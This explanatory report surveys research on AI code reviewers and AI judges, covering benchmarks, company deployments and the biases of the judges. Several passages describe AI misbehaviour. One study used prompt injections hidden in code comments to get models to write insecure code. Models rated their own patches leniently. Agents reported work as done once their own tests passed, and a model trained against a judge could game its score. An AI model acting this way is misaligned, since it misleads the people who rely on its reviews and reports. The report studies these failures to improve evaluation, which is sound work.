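OpenAI had people judge AI review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised a lot of false alarms. When it had the whole project and could run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for code review, did better still. Trębacz and colleagues, who reported the results, don't separate the effect of seeing the project from the effect of running the code.

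Giving a model access to the project's files doesn't always help much. In SWR-Bench, models that could explore the files had only slightly higher F1 scores than when they got just the changes and a simple prompt: 13.1% versus 11.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 12.2% versus 11.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may be better at working out which files to open.

Running code helps most with warnings that something *could* go wrong. In one false alarm from SWR-Bench, a model warned that a line would crash if a variable held the wrong type of data, but the same set of changes ensured that the variable always held the right type. If the model had tried to cause the crash by running the code, it would have failed and could have dropped the warning.

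A reproduced bug is also quicker for people to check. Suppose the noisy reviewer from the worked example attached a short test to every report, which cut the time to check each one from 15 minutes to three. Checking all 120 would take six hours instead of 30, so the team would gain 18 hours instead of losing six. In practice the gain would be larger, because the reviewer couldn't produce a convincing test for most of its false alarms and could leave them out.

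However, requiring a failing test for every bug report would leave some real bugs unreported. For example, a fault that appears only when two customers buy the last item at the same instant is hard to trigger in a test, and a reviewer might spot it more easily by reading the code.

Running a program also doesn't show what it *should* do. When the professional programmers in Basili and Selby's study ran the programs, their inputs made 62% of the faults visible in the output, but they noticed only about 70% of those and took the other wrong results for correct ones. A model can make the same mistake if nobody has told it that the £12 on the screen should be £5.

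### What companies report

AI companies now use AI reviewers on their own code. OpenAI's reviewer checks every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments.

That isn't the same as a precision of 52.7%, since a developer may ignore a correct comment about something trivial, or make a pointless change because it's quicker than arguing, especially if Codex does the editing. Still, developers would probably not act on half of the comments if they found most of them useless.

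Authors responded to 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written by people, and 46% on those written entirely by Codex. In a separate test on bugs OpenAI already knew about, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. This may be because Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model and miss the same things. Codex's bugs may also be harder to find because it has already avoided the obvious ones.

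Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search each pull request for bugs in parallel, then try to rule out false alarms and rank the rest. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, thousands of times as much as the single reviews in SWR-Bench. After Anthropic began using the system internally, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

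The rise to 54% shows that many more pull requests now get some real scrutiny, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the agents found or missed. The 1% is probably too low, because an engineer in a hurry may skip a bad comment without marking it. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for human comments.

Two of Anthropic's cases are more persuasive because people could check them. In one case, the system warned that a routine-looking one-line change would have stopped a service from verifying its users. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. In the other, the system was checking a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage program, and found a bug in the adjacent code that silently erased the program's stored encryption keys every time it synchronised. The bug was already in the project, so anyone who had reviewed that code before had missed it. Anthropic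 sells the system and chose these examples, so they can't show how often it succeeds, but they do show that it can find real bugs that people overlook.

*RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Meta's automatic reviewer had examined more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The merged changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of code that people had reviewed.

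RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) screens changes for risk, so the changes it merges will tend to be ones that were already safe. Suppose simple changes cause an incident once in 10,000 merges and complicated ones once in 200, regardless of who reviews them. A reviewer that handled only simple changes would have one-fiftieth the incident rate of people who handled only complicated ones, even if it never found a bug. To learn whether RADAR reviews better than people do, Meta would have to randomly assign similar changes to RADAR or to human reviewers and compare the incident rates.

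## AI judges at rating quality and predicting what developers accept

To test an AI judge on how readable a change is or whether a colleague would want it, researchers have to compare its judgments with people's opinions or choices. They can't count these qualities the way Meta can count production incidents. The results vary widely, mostly depending on how fully those people had written down what they wanted.

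### Thirteen judges and developers' own choices

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 AI judges on choices that developers had made between two pieces of AI output. They used about 500 choices from each of three settings:

- Completion: while a developer is typing, a plug-in offers two ways to continue the code, and the developer inserts one.
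- Editing: the developer selects some code, describes a change, and picks one of two edited versions.
- Chat: the developer asks for help with code and picks the better of two answers.

The judges saw the same two options along with the request or the surrounding code. Their instructions were to choose the better option, not to guess which one the developer had picked.

Mittal and colleagues checked for order bias by asking every question twice, with the options swapped. Their main results count only the pairs on which a judge made the same choice both times:

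| Judge | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 54.0% | 64.5% |
| Best of the 13 | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even the best judges beat chance by only 6 to 18 points. The strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are from 2025 and are well behind those of December 2026.

These percentages make judges that often change their answers look better than they are. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically for judging, had the best chat result. But the paper's other accuracy figures, which apparently count a changed answer as wrong, imply that it gave consistent answers on only about 36% of the chat pairs. GPT-5 mini was slightly less accurate (65.6%) but consistent on about 88%.

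A team that asks a judge only once can't tell which answers would change if the two options were swapped, so it can't discard them. An answer that changes with the order is right in one of the two orders, so it makes sense to count it as half a point. Scored this way, the best judges get about 65% for completion (Claude Sonnet 4), 54% for editing (Skywork Critic, another specialised judge) and 64% for chat (GPT-5 mini).

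An AI judge that scores well on a general test may not do well on code. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on one such test, RewardBench, but did barely better than chance on the edits.

### Did people do better?

Mittal and colleagues also had people judge 30 examples from each setting. The majority vote matched the original developer's choice in 83.3% of completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chats. Thirty examples per setting are too few to conclude that people are much better than AI at this. For edits, the vote matched in 20 of 30 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%.

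A majority vote is also usually more accurate than a single reviewer. Suppose three people voted, which seems likely because three engineers had annotated 30 examples from each setting. If each is right 64% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in

$$0.64^3 + 3 \times 0.64^2 \times 0.36 \approx 0.70$$

or 70% of cases. So the chat result could come from people who were individually no better than GPT-5 mini. The same calculation gives about 74% per person for completion and 61% for editing, compared with 65% and 54% for the best judges. In practice the annotators probably shared some mistakes, in which case each person's accuracy was closer to the majority's. People probably did beat the judges on completion, but the evidence for the other two settings is weak.

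Even the annotators' majority vote failed to predict a third of the editing choices. The annotators hadn't written the code and didn't know what the developer planned to do next. A developer might choose the one-line shipping function because the shop is about to replace the whole file, which nobody could tell from the code. Missing information therefore accounts for some of the gap between the AI judges' scores and 100%.

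### What the judges valued

To find out why judges and developers chose differently, Mittal and colleagues went through these steps for each setting:

1. GPT-4o listed differences between the two options in a sample of pairs. Three engineers also wrote down why they preferred one option to the other. A model merged the two sources into ten criteria, such as clarity and error handling.
2. GPT-5.1 decided, for every pair and every criterion, whether one option did better or the two were equal.
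3. A statistical model estimated how much weight the developers' choices gave to each criterion, and similar models did the same for each judge.
4. Mittal and colleagues compared the judges' weights with the developers'.

In code completion, the judges gave less weight than developers did to clear, explicit code and more to whether the logic fitted the task. GPT-5's weight for clarity was 0.50 lower than the developers'. The weights are on a logarithmic scale, so if being clearer doubled the odds that a developer would choose an option, it would raise the odds that GPT-5 would choose it by only about 20%.

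The judges also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they gave more weight to explanations of the code than developers did, and less to whether the answer used knowledge of the developer's field.

In one of the completion examples, a function takes a list of daily share prices and counts, for each day, how long the price has been at or below that day's level. One version handled every day in the same loop. The other set the first day's answer on its own line and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the version with the extra line, but of the eight judges that gave consistent answers, five chose the shorter one. Many teams of engineers would probably split similarly.

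In one editing example, the developer preferred more comments and less protection against errors, while the judge preferred the opposite. A judge would likewise have good reason to favor the shipping function's check for unknown countries if it wasn't told that customers choose their country from a menu.

The individual weights are less certain than the accuracy figures. With 30 criteria and 13 judges, 35 of the 390 comparisons showed a statistically detectable gap, and chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% threshold. The gaps cluster on a few criteria, but that could be because every judge in a setting was compared with the same estimate of what developers valued. If the 500 completion choices happened to overstate how much developers care about clarity, all the judges would seem to undervalue it.

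### Google's judge and the rubrics behind it

An AI judge can do much better if somebody tells it what to look for. Shi and colleagues at Google, whose experiment showed how much rubrics affect human raters, also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge their larger set of 115 bug fixes. The model received the bug description, the patch and the rubric for that bug, then called the patch valid or invalid. The researchers compared its answers with the verdict of three human raters, who discussed any patch they had disagreed on.

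The judge's kappa with the human verdict was 0.75 on the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start, and 0.57 on all 115, which include the harder cases where they had not. The published results imply that the judge matched the human verdict on 71 of the 81 undisputed patches but only 19 of the 34 disputed ones. Calling every disputed patch invalid would have matched the human verdict on 25.

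It approved 22 of the 71 invalid patches but refused only three of the 44 valid ones, which makes it a useful first filter for patches from a repair tool. A team could discard all 52 patches it refused and lose little, because 49 of them were invalid. People would still have to check the 63 it approved, since about a third of those were invalid.

The human raters' average kappa against the final verdict was 0.76, clearly higher than the judge's, but the comparison favors them because each had helped decide that verdict. A fairer test is how often the judge and a human rater each agree with one other rater. Two raters agreed on about 80% of patches on average, counting every pair as agreeing on undisputed patches and one pair in three as agreeing on disputed ones. The published results don't include individual votes, but they imply that the judge agreed with a single rater on between 72% and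 81% of patches, or about 77% if the final verdict always followed the majority. The judge may therefore have been only a few percentage points behind an ordinary rater.

However, the judge owed much of this performance to the people who had corrected the AI-drafted rubrics. Shi and colleagues tested what happened without that help:

| What the judge received | Kappa on all 115 patches |
|---|---|
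| The rubric after people corrected it | 0.57 |
| The original developers' fix, without a rubric | 0.39 |
| The AI's draft rubric, uncorrected | 0.38 |
| An AI rubric written without the standard template | 0.29 |

The judge recognised only 66% of the valid patches with the uncorrected drafts, compared with 93% after the corrections. The 0.57 is a fair measure of how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could help grade repair tools on old bugs, but it probably overstates how well the model would do in everyday review, where there is no finished fix to base a rubric on.

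Even with good instructions, the judge made some careless mistakes. In the larger pool from which the 115 patches came, it rejected five patches partly because it predicted they wouldn't compile, although all five had compiled and passed the test for the bug. Running the code could have prevented those mistakes.

### High agreement on rules, and a misleading 92%

In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a more clear-cut task. Coding agents had to build programs, such as a bookshop's management system, from written instructions. Tests checked whether the programs worked, and the judge checked whether they broke the assignment's rules, for instance by using a forbidden library or changing a protected file.

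The judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 85.2% of these yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.71. Those two figures imply that chance agreement would be about 49%, so the result can't be explained by most answers being the same. The paper also reports a strong correlation between the judge's readability scores and the average human ratings, which suggests that a judge can sometimes track people's opinions on less clear-cut questions too. The main text doesn't name the judge model.

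A higher percentage from another study is much weaker evidence. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on refactorings, which are changes meant to improve code without altering what it does. The test used 146 before-and-after pairs of Java code from real projects. Developers had renamed a variable in 62 pairs and moved some lines into a separate method in the other 84. GPT-5 mini preferred the new version in 91.8% of the pairs and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%. The paper treats these figures as agreement with human reviewers.

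But the new version always counted as the right answer and always came second, so a program that always answered "second" would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether a model recognises good refactoring or just tends to pick changed code or the second option. According to the paper's description of the dataset, the human reviewers had confirmed that the refactorings were correct and left the program's behaviour unchanged, but that doesn't mean they preferred the new code.

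The paper reports a kappa of 0.73 between the two models, but its counts give a kappa of about 0.09. The models gave the same answer on 115 of the 146 pairs, or 79%, and they would have agreed on about 77% by chance because both chose the new version so often.

At least one model failed to choose the new version in 29% of the pairs where a developer had moved code into a separate method, and in 15% of those where a developer had renamed a variable. Amorim and colleagues read all 33 of these cases and attributed 13 to missing context, such as which other parts of the program shared the same data. In another ten, the model drew too broad a conclusion from the code, for example by assuming that shorter code had lost a function that had only moved elsewhere. Moved code probably causes more trouble because a reader may need to see the rest of the class to tell whether a new method belongs there,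 whereas the line itself is usually enough to tell that `weight_kg` is a better name than `a`.

### FrontierCode: maintainers write the rules

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that tries to put a maintainer's standards into writing before any grading starts. The company Cognition released it in June 2026 to test whether coding agents can write patches that a project would merge. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to create 150 tasks based on their own code, and spent more than 40 hours on each. Every task has a rubric, and an AI grades only some of it:

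| What the rubric covers | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Runs tests, which an AI may first adapt to fit the patch |
| Does it break anything, or fail the project's formatting checks? | Runs the project's own commands |
| Are the agent's own tests meaningful? | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Applies limits on files and lines, sometimes with an AI check |
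| Does it follow the project's conventions and read well? | Has an AI score the changes against a written criterion |

The maintainer marks some requirements as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the requirements it meets.

In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same for now, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so Claude's patch failed. A judge without the rubric might have approved the patch because it printed the right text, as might some human reviewers.

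Letting an AI adapt the tests keeps them from failing correct code over details such as the wording of an error message. But the AI may also adapt a test so that a real mistake passes.

Cognition checked the rubrics unusually thoroughly. Each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a good solution that differed from the standard one to see whether the rubric would wrongly reject it. The author also had to write four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out as intended. Other contributors and a Cognition researcher then reviewed the task.

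These checks should catch many bad rubrics, and they test the AI grader on a few solutions whose quality the author already knows. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often the AI grader agreed with maintainers on new patches. They claim 81% fewer grading errors than other benchmarks, based on an analysis of agents' attempts, but elsewhere they describe the same figure as 81% fewer wrongly accepted solutions, compared only with SWE-Bench Pro.

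Small errors in the grader could matter a great deal because a patch that fails any one blocker scores zero. Suppose an AI graded four blockers for a task and wrongly failed good patches on each one 5% of the time. If those errors were independent, about 19% of good patches would score zero.

Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people define good AI-written code. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of models' training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the scores but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

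Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) gives some reassurance that the benchmark doesn't favour the company's own models. SWE-2, apparently the successor to Cognition's SWE-1.6, came third of six models on the old version with 50.0% and last on the new one with 23.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These scores measure how well the models write code to a maintainer's standards, not how well they judge other people's code.

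### Written requirements and private reasons

Converting the accuracy figures of Mittal and colleagues to kappa puts them on roughly the same scale as the other results. Kappa here is twice the accuracy minus 1, because chance agreement is 50% when a judge sees two options in both orders.

| What the judge had to match | What it had to go on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view on broken rules (ProjDevBench) | The assignment's written rules | 0.71 |
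| Group verdict on bug fixes (Google) | A rubric that people had corrected | 0.57 |
| The same group verdict | The original developers' fix | 0.39 |
| One developer's choice of completion | The surrounding code | about 0.30 |
| One developer's choice of edit | The surrounding code and a short request | about 0.07 |

Agreement falls as the requirements become less explicit, but the standard of comparison also changes. The first three rows use the combined verdict of several people, and the last two use one person's choice, which is noisier and harder for anyone to predict.

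The two Google rows are a cleaner comparison because they share the same patches, model and human verdicts. Replacing the original fix with a corrected rubric raised kappa by 0.18. Part of that improvement is expected because the human raters had used the same rubrics.

A more capable model should make fewer careless mistakes and infer more from the code around a change. Cognition still finds that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, though it was describing agents that write code. Some preferences can't be inferred from the code, however capable the judge. If a developer prefers the one-line shipping function because the shop is about to replace the file, the judge needs to know about the replacement.

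A team's quickest way to get better verdicts from an AI judge may therefore be to write down what its reviewers keep having to explain. A note like "customers choose the country from a menu, so don't check it again" would resolve one argument about the shipping function for both an AI judge and a new colleague.

### One reviewer against one machine

These studies don't establish whether an AI judge is better than a typical reviewer at rating quality. Mittal and colleagues compared the judges with a majority vote, and the Google raters were scored against a verdict they had helped to decide.

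A direct test would need two versions of each change from a real project and a panel of engineers who know that project. An AI judge and another engineer from the same team, neither of them on the panel, would compare the same pairs using the same files and background information. Whichever matched the panel's majority more often would be better at predicting what the team prefers.

Such a study would have to be large. If exactly one of the two contestants is right on 40% of the pairs, detecting a 15-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 140 pairs, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,250. Testing several engineers would also be better than testing one, who might be unusually good or bad.

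Researchers could also compare the engineer and the AI on results instead of opinions. Each would choose the version they expected to be easier to change, and other developers, assigned at random, would then make the same change to one version or the other. Only the pairs on which the engineer and the AI disagreed would need testing, so if they agreed on 140 of 200 pairs, the researchers would have to pay developers to work on only the other 60. Completion times would still vary between developers, so each version would need several people. But this test could show that the AI was better even if the whole panel shared a mistaken idea of what makes code easy to change.

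## Systematic errors of AI judges and code written to please them

A team that can't run such a test might instead ask an AI judge several times and average the answers. Averaging works well with human reviewers because different engineers' errors rarely coincide, but it may do almost nothing with a model, since each run can repeat the same mistake.

Suppose raters score a file from 0 to 10. An engineer's score is typically 2 points away from the file's true quality, and a model's is only 1.5 away. If σ is one rater's typical error and ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, the typical error of the average of $k$ ratings is

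$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Let ρ be 0.2 for two engineers and 0.9 for two runs of the model:

| Ratings averaged | Engineers' typical error | Model's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| Unlimited | 0.89 | 1.42 |

A single run of the model outperforms one engineer, but three engineers do better than any number of runs. The model's consistency makes it look dependable, but also means that repeated runs add hardly any information.

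The two correlations are rough guesses based on forecasting research. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three different models correlated at 0.77 on average across 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Errors from repeated runs of one model should correlate even more strongly. But the gap between models and people may be smaller for code, because all sensible forecasters are wrong together when an unlikely event happens, and because the human range comes from separate research.

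Repeated runs are more useful for finding bugs because, as Zeng and colleagues found, each run can turn up different ones. But rerunning a model won't help with a bug that the model never recognises as one.

### A model's liking for its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own patches leniently. Models rated the correctness of patches in a new conversation, in the next message after writing the patch, or in the same reply as the patch. Running the tests showed which patches worked.

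GPT-5's AUC was 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in the message after writing them, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same reply. The AUC fell mainly because GPT-5 gave its failed patches higher scores. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats and stayed at 0.99, so the format alone doesn't explain the drop. AI judges rarely get near 0.99 in other tests of correctness, so the drop is more informative than the starting level.

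In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in a project's comments that led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve one of these insecure patches when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Just telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation had little effect. Giving one of the models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

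People have a similar weakness. Khullar and colleagues cite research on commitment bias, in which people keep investing in a failing plan because they started it, and choice-supportive bias, in which they remember their past choices too favourably. Having a colleague review the code partly avoids both biases.

It is less clear whether models also prefer their own answers when they choose between two. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of this preference was justified, because stronger models favoured their own answers more and those answers were often better. Unjustified preference appeared mainly where the judge was bad at the task, and reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

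*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known papers with a correction for the judge's uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong is probably also unsure when it compares answers to that question, so it may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. The study attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The evidence that a model rates its own patch too highly in the same conversation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it recognises and favours its own style.

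### Confident comments and useless code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues took solutions to programming-contest problems and changed only things that don't affect what the code does. Judges then had to say whether each solution was correct, without running it. The table gives the share of wrong Python solutions that three of the judges correctly rejected:

| Change to the wrong solution | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
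|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 81% | 64% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 51% | 65% | 52% |
| A comment implying an expert author | 61% | 81% | 60% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 55% | 69% | 52% |
| One function that the program never uses | 67% | 80% | 57% |
| A comment implying a beginner | 71% | 87% | 68% |

These judges are from 2024 and early 2025. An unsupported claim of correctness made all three accept wrong code more often, while a claim of expertise made little difference. The beginner's comment made the judges stricter, but they also rejected more correct solutions.

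Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight did. Gemini approved 53% of the wrong solutions with eight unused functions, compared with 37% of the originals. The additions made the code more than five times as long.

Human reviewers share some of these weaknesses. An official-looking difficulty score changed students' ratings in experiments by Wyrich and colleagues, and engineers rated an author as less competent when they believed the author had used AI. But a person would find random 24-letter names tiring to read and is unlikely to take them as a sign of quality.

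Newer judges can still be misled by a false description. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents, including Claude Opus 5, on real bugs. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both described the intended behavior. Running the code could have shown that it behaved differently.

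The evidence that AI judges prefer long answers is more mixed than usually claimed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges two pieces of code, one right and one wrong, and attached a description to whichever came first. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, normally picked the first answer slightly more often than the second. When the description called the first answer "extended, highly detailed", the model picked it less than a third of the time on code generation and about 45% of the time on code repair.

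Describing the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant had the opposite effect. On code generation, the model then chose almost entirely by these descriptions, and was right 93% of the time when the first answer was correct and 8% when that answer was wrong.

The paper reports similar effects for a GPT model, but those figures are hard to accept. When the right answer comes first, GPT's overall accuracy on code generation is exactly 12.48 points above that of Qwen3-4B, another small model, in all 12 conditions. Separate measurements of two models wouldn't differ by exactly the same amount every time. This is also a reason for some caution about the rest of the paper.

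### Failed code that looks thorough

Faros AI sells software that compares coding models on a customer's past work. In *The effort halo*, it audited its own AI judge, which scores patches from 0 to 1 against a rubric written by another model. The audit covered patches by seven models, all of which failed every test for their task. If the judge scored patches only on function, the failed patches of models that solved more tasks should have scored higher.

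That was broadly true, with exceptions. The highest average score on these complete failures, 0.86, went to a model that had solved only 16% of the tasks. A model that had solved 33% scored lower, although its failures looked closer to working to the people who read them. Faros AI thinks the judge rewards code organised the way a careful engineer would organise it.

One problem with this conclusion is that the tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, about 30% of which OpenAI judged to be broken. If the tests require something the task doesn't state, a good patch can fail all of them, and the judge's high score is right. Faros AI looked for patches that failed only because of a mechanical fault, such as a broken import, and on another benchmark these made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures. But that check might not catch tests with unreasonable requirements.

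The other problem is how the company tried to isolate style. It kept the model the same and changed the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with one harness and 0.47 with another. But a harness can also affect how close a patch comes to working, so the gap isn't purely due to style.

Faros AI's direct experiments are more convincing, and they gave the opposite result. Adding comments, including ones that praised the patch, changed the scores by less than 0.01. Adding logging and error handling to failed Python patches lowered their scores by 0.05, mainly because the rubric penalised changes outside the task's scope. So the tricks that worked on older judges did not work on this one. However, Faros AI was testing its own product. A proper independent test would reorganise wrong patches without changing what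 they do, then check whether the scores rise. The unused functions that Moon and colleagues added are the closest thing to that, but they are a much cruder disguise.

### When the writer is also the reviewer

Suppose a model assumes that country codes always arrive in capital letters. It writes a shipping function that doesn't handle "uk", tests it with "UK", and then approves the code in review because of the same assumption.

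In a survey of 377 engineers and managers by the publisher LeadDev, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. 82% also said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code, though 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail.

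Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using one to review another's code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, and that the overlap is greater for more accurate models and for those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Neither result comes from code review.

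The most direct evidence on code comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by two researchers at Amazon (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code that the model had left after the previous one. On the first attempt, all ten models failed to complete the same 16% of chains. If their failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one such chain out of 280. This rules out independent failures, but it doesn't prove that the models made the same mistakes, because some chains are harder than others.

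The ten models then reviewed their own and each other's work. Each judged 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, without being told which model had written them, and could write and run tests. They were right 53% of the time. Seven of the ten, including all the Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

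That looks much worse than the bug-finding results for AI reviewers, probably because of how the wrong code was chosen. The model that made each mistake had already failed to catch it, so most of the easy ones were gone. A reviewer faces the same kind of mistakes when an agent has tested its own work before submitting it. The study measures only whether code passes hidden tests, and models wrote the specifications, so a few of the "wrong" implementations may be reasonable readings of an unclear request.

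### Code written for the judge

The code discussed so far was not written to score well with the judge. But when a company uses the judge's score as a reward to train a model, the model becomes more likely to write whatever scores well.

The 275-line rule for maintainability, which agreed with experts' labels on 91% of files, is a good toy case. If we reward a model for following this rule and give it the online shop's discount file, 800 lines of tangled special cases, it can cut the file into three pieces of about 267 lines each. That replaces one failing file with three passing ones and raises the score from 0% to 100%.

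This helps nobody, because whoever changes a discount must now work out which of three files to open, and every special case is still there. In the experiment by Sjøberg and colleagues, the system with files about twice as long took less time to update. The model could also pass by deleting comments and error handling, or by putting several statements on one line, which would make the code worse.

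The 91% accuracy was measured on files written by people who weren't trying to score well on the rule. Those files were often short because they did one thing. Once short files are rewarded, a short file may be only a piece of a long one, so the 91% no longer applies.

An AI judge's score depends on far more than a patch's length, so training a model to raise that score should improve many things. Suppose the score is the sum of a patch's quality and a bonus for its style, which vary equally and independently. A company generates 100 patches for each task and trains the model on the highest-scoring one. On average, that patch will be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, but also 1.8 above the mean in style bonus. An unbiased judge would have picked a patch 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

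So the code gets better at first. But once quality is hard to improve and it is still easy to add more of the style the judge favours, further training mostly adds style. Anything the judge doesn't check, such as how the program behaves when a payment fails halfway, can get worse without lowering the score.

Experiments on judges show that some of these shortcuts are easy. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, a model could raise its approval rate by adding unused functions. The same kind of padding would lower its score with Faros AI's judge, which suggests that a specific rubric helps. But Faros AI tried only a few kinds of edit, and none of these experiments trained a model against the judge. Such training generates a huge number of variations and reinforces those that score well, including tricks that no researcher thought to test.

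Coding agents already have a milder version of the problem with their own tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents reported a request as done once those tests passed, even though passing them barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedy is to ask for the review in a new conversation. That kept GPT-5's AUC at 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' study. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found almost no benefit in a smaller experiment, with an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the old one. Starting a new conversation takes little effort, so there's no good reason to skip it.

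Swapping the order of two answers removes only the bias that depends on position. For example, without any added description, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right 61% of the time on code generation when the correct answer came first and 44% when it came second. But a confident comment moves with its code, so a judge misled by it will choose the same wrong answer both times and pass the consistency check.

Mixing models helps less than one might expect. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, nine different models whose errors correlate at 0.77 would have a typical error of 1.34, compared with 1.43 for nine runs of one model and 1.07 for nine engineers.

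Song tested whether mixing models improves review, using 30 documents and pieces of code written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Only a third of the material was code, and Song had to discard one set of records because their origin was doubtful.

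*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) also suggests that a review's usefulness depends on which model wrote the code and which model reviewed it. The reviewers checked solutions to 116 programming problems without being able to run the code. Review improved GPT-5.5's drafts, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate reviewer. No reviewer improved Opus's drafts, because some reviews replaced working solutions with broken ones.

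Running code is the strongest remedy in principle, but letting a judge run it isn't enough. The reviewers in the BOBA study could run tests and still did little better than chance. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, running code made up only 8% of what the agents did. Asking a judge to think up test cases without running them barely reduced the biases that Moon and colleagues measured, and made the judge slightly less accurate on unaltered code.

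A check that doesn't share the writer's assumptions helps. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that a hidden test had failed, without saying which one, and let them try one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing test led to more repairs. However, the extra round of repairs broke working features in another 3% to 9% of chains. For the shipping function, such a check could be a list of real orders, including the ones where customers typed "uk".

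Teams should read an AI reviewer's comments even when it approves the patch, because they may describe a defect. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models plausible-looking patches, many of them wrong. In one setting, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches but described the defect in 16 of those reviews.

Calibration means comparing a judge's scores with more trustworthy results and correcting for the difference. Faros AI uses tests to estimate how much its judge overrates each model's code, then adjusts close comparisons and treats differences below 0.07 as ties. A difference of 0.07 corresponds to about ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved, so the judge can't rank models that perform similarly. The correction also requires checking enough patches. If the judge's errors on single patches typically vary by 0.2, checking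 25 patches gives the average error to within about 0.08, and checking 100 gives it to within 0.04.

Readability has no such tests, so a team has to calibrate the judge on people's ratings and accept whatever biases those people share. Correcting a judge's average score also doesn't make its individual verdicts right. If it scores one bad patch far too high and one good patch far too low, its average may already be correct.

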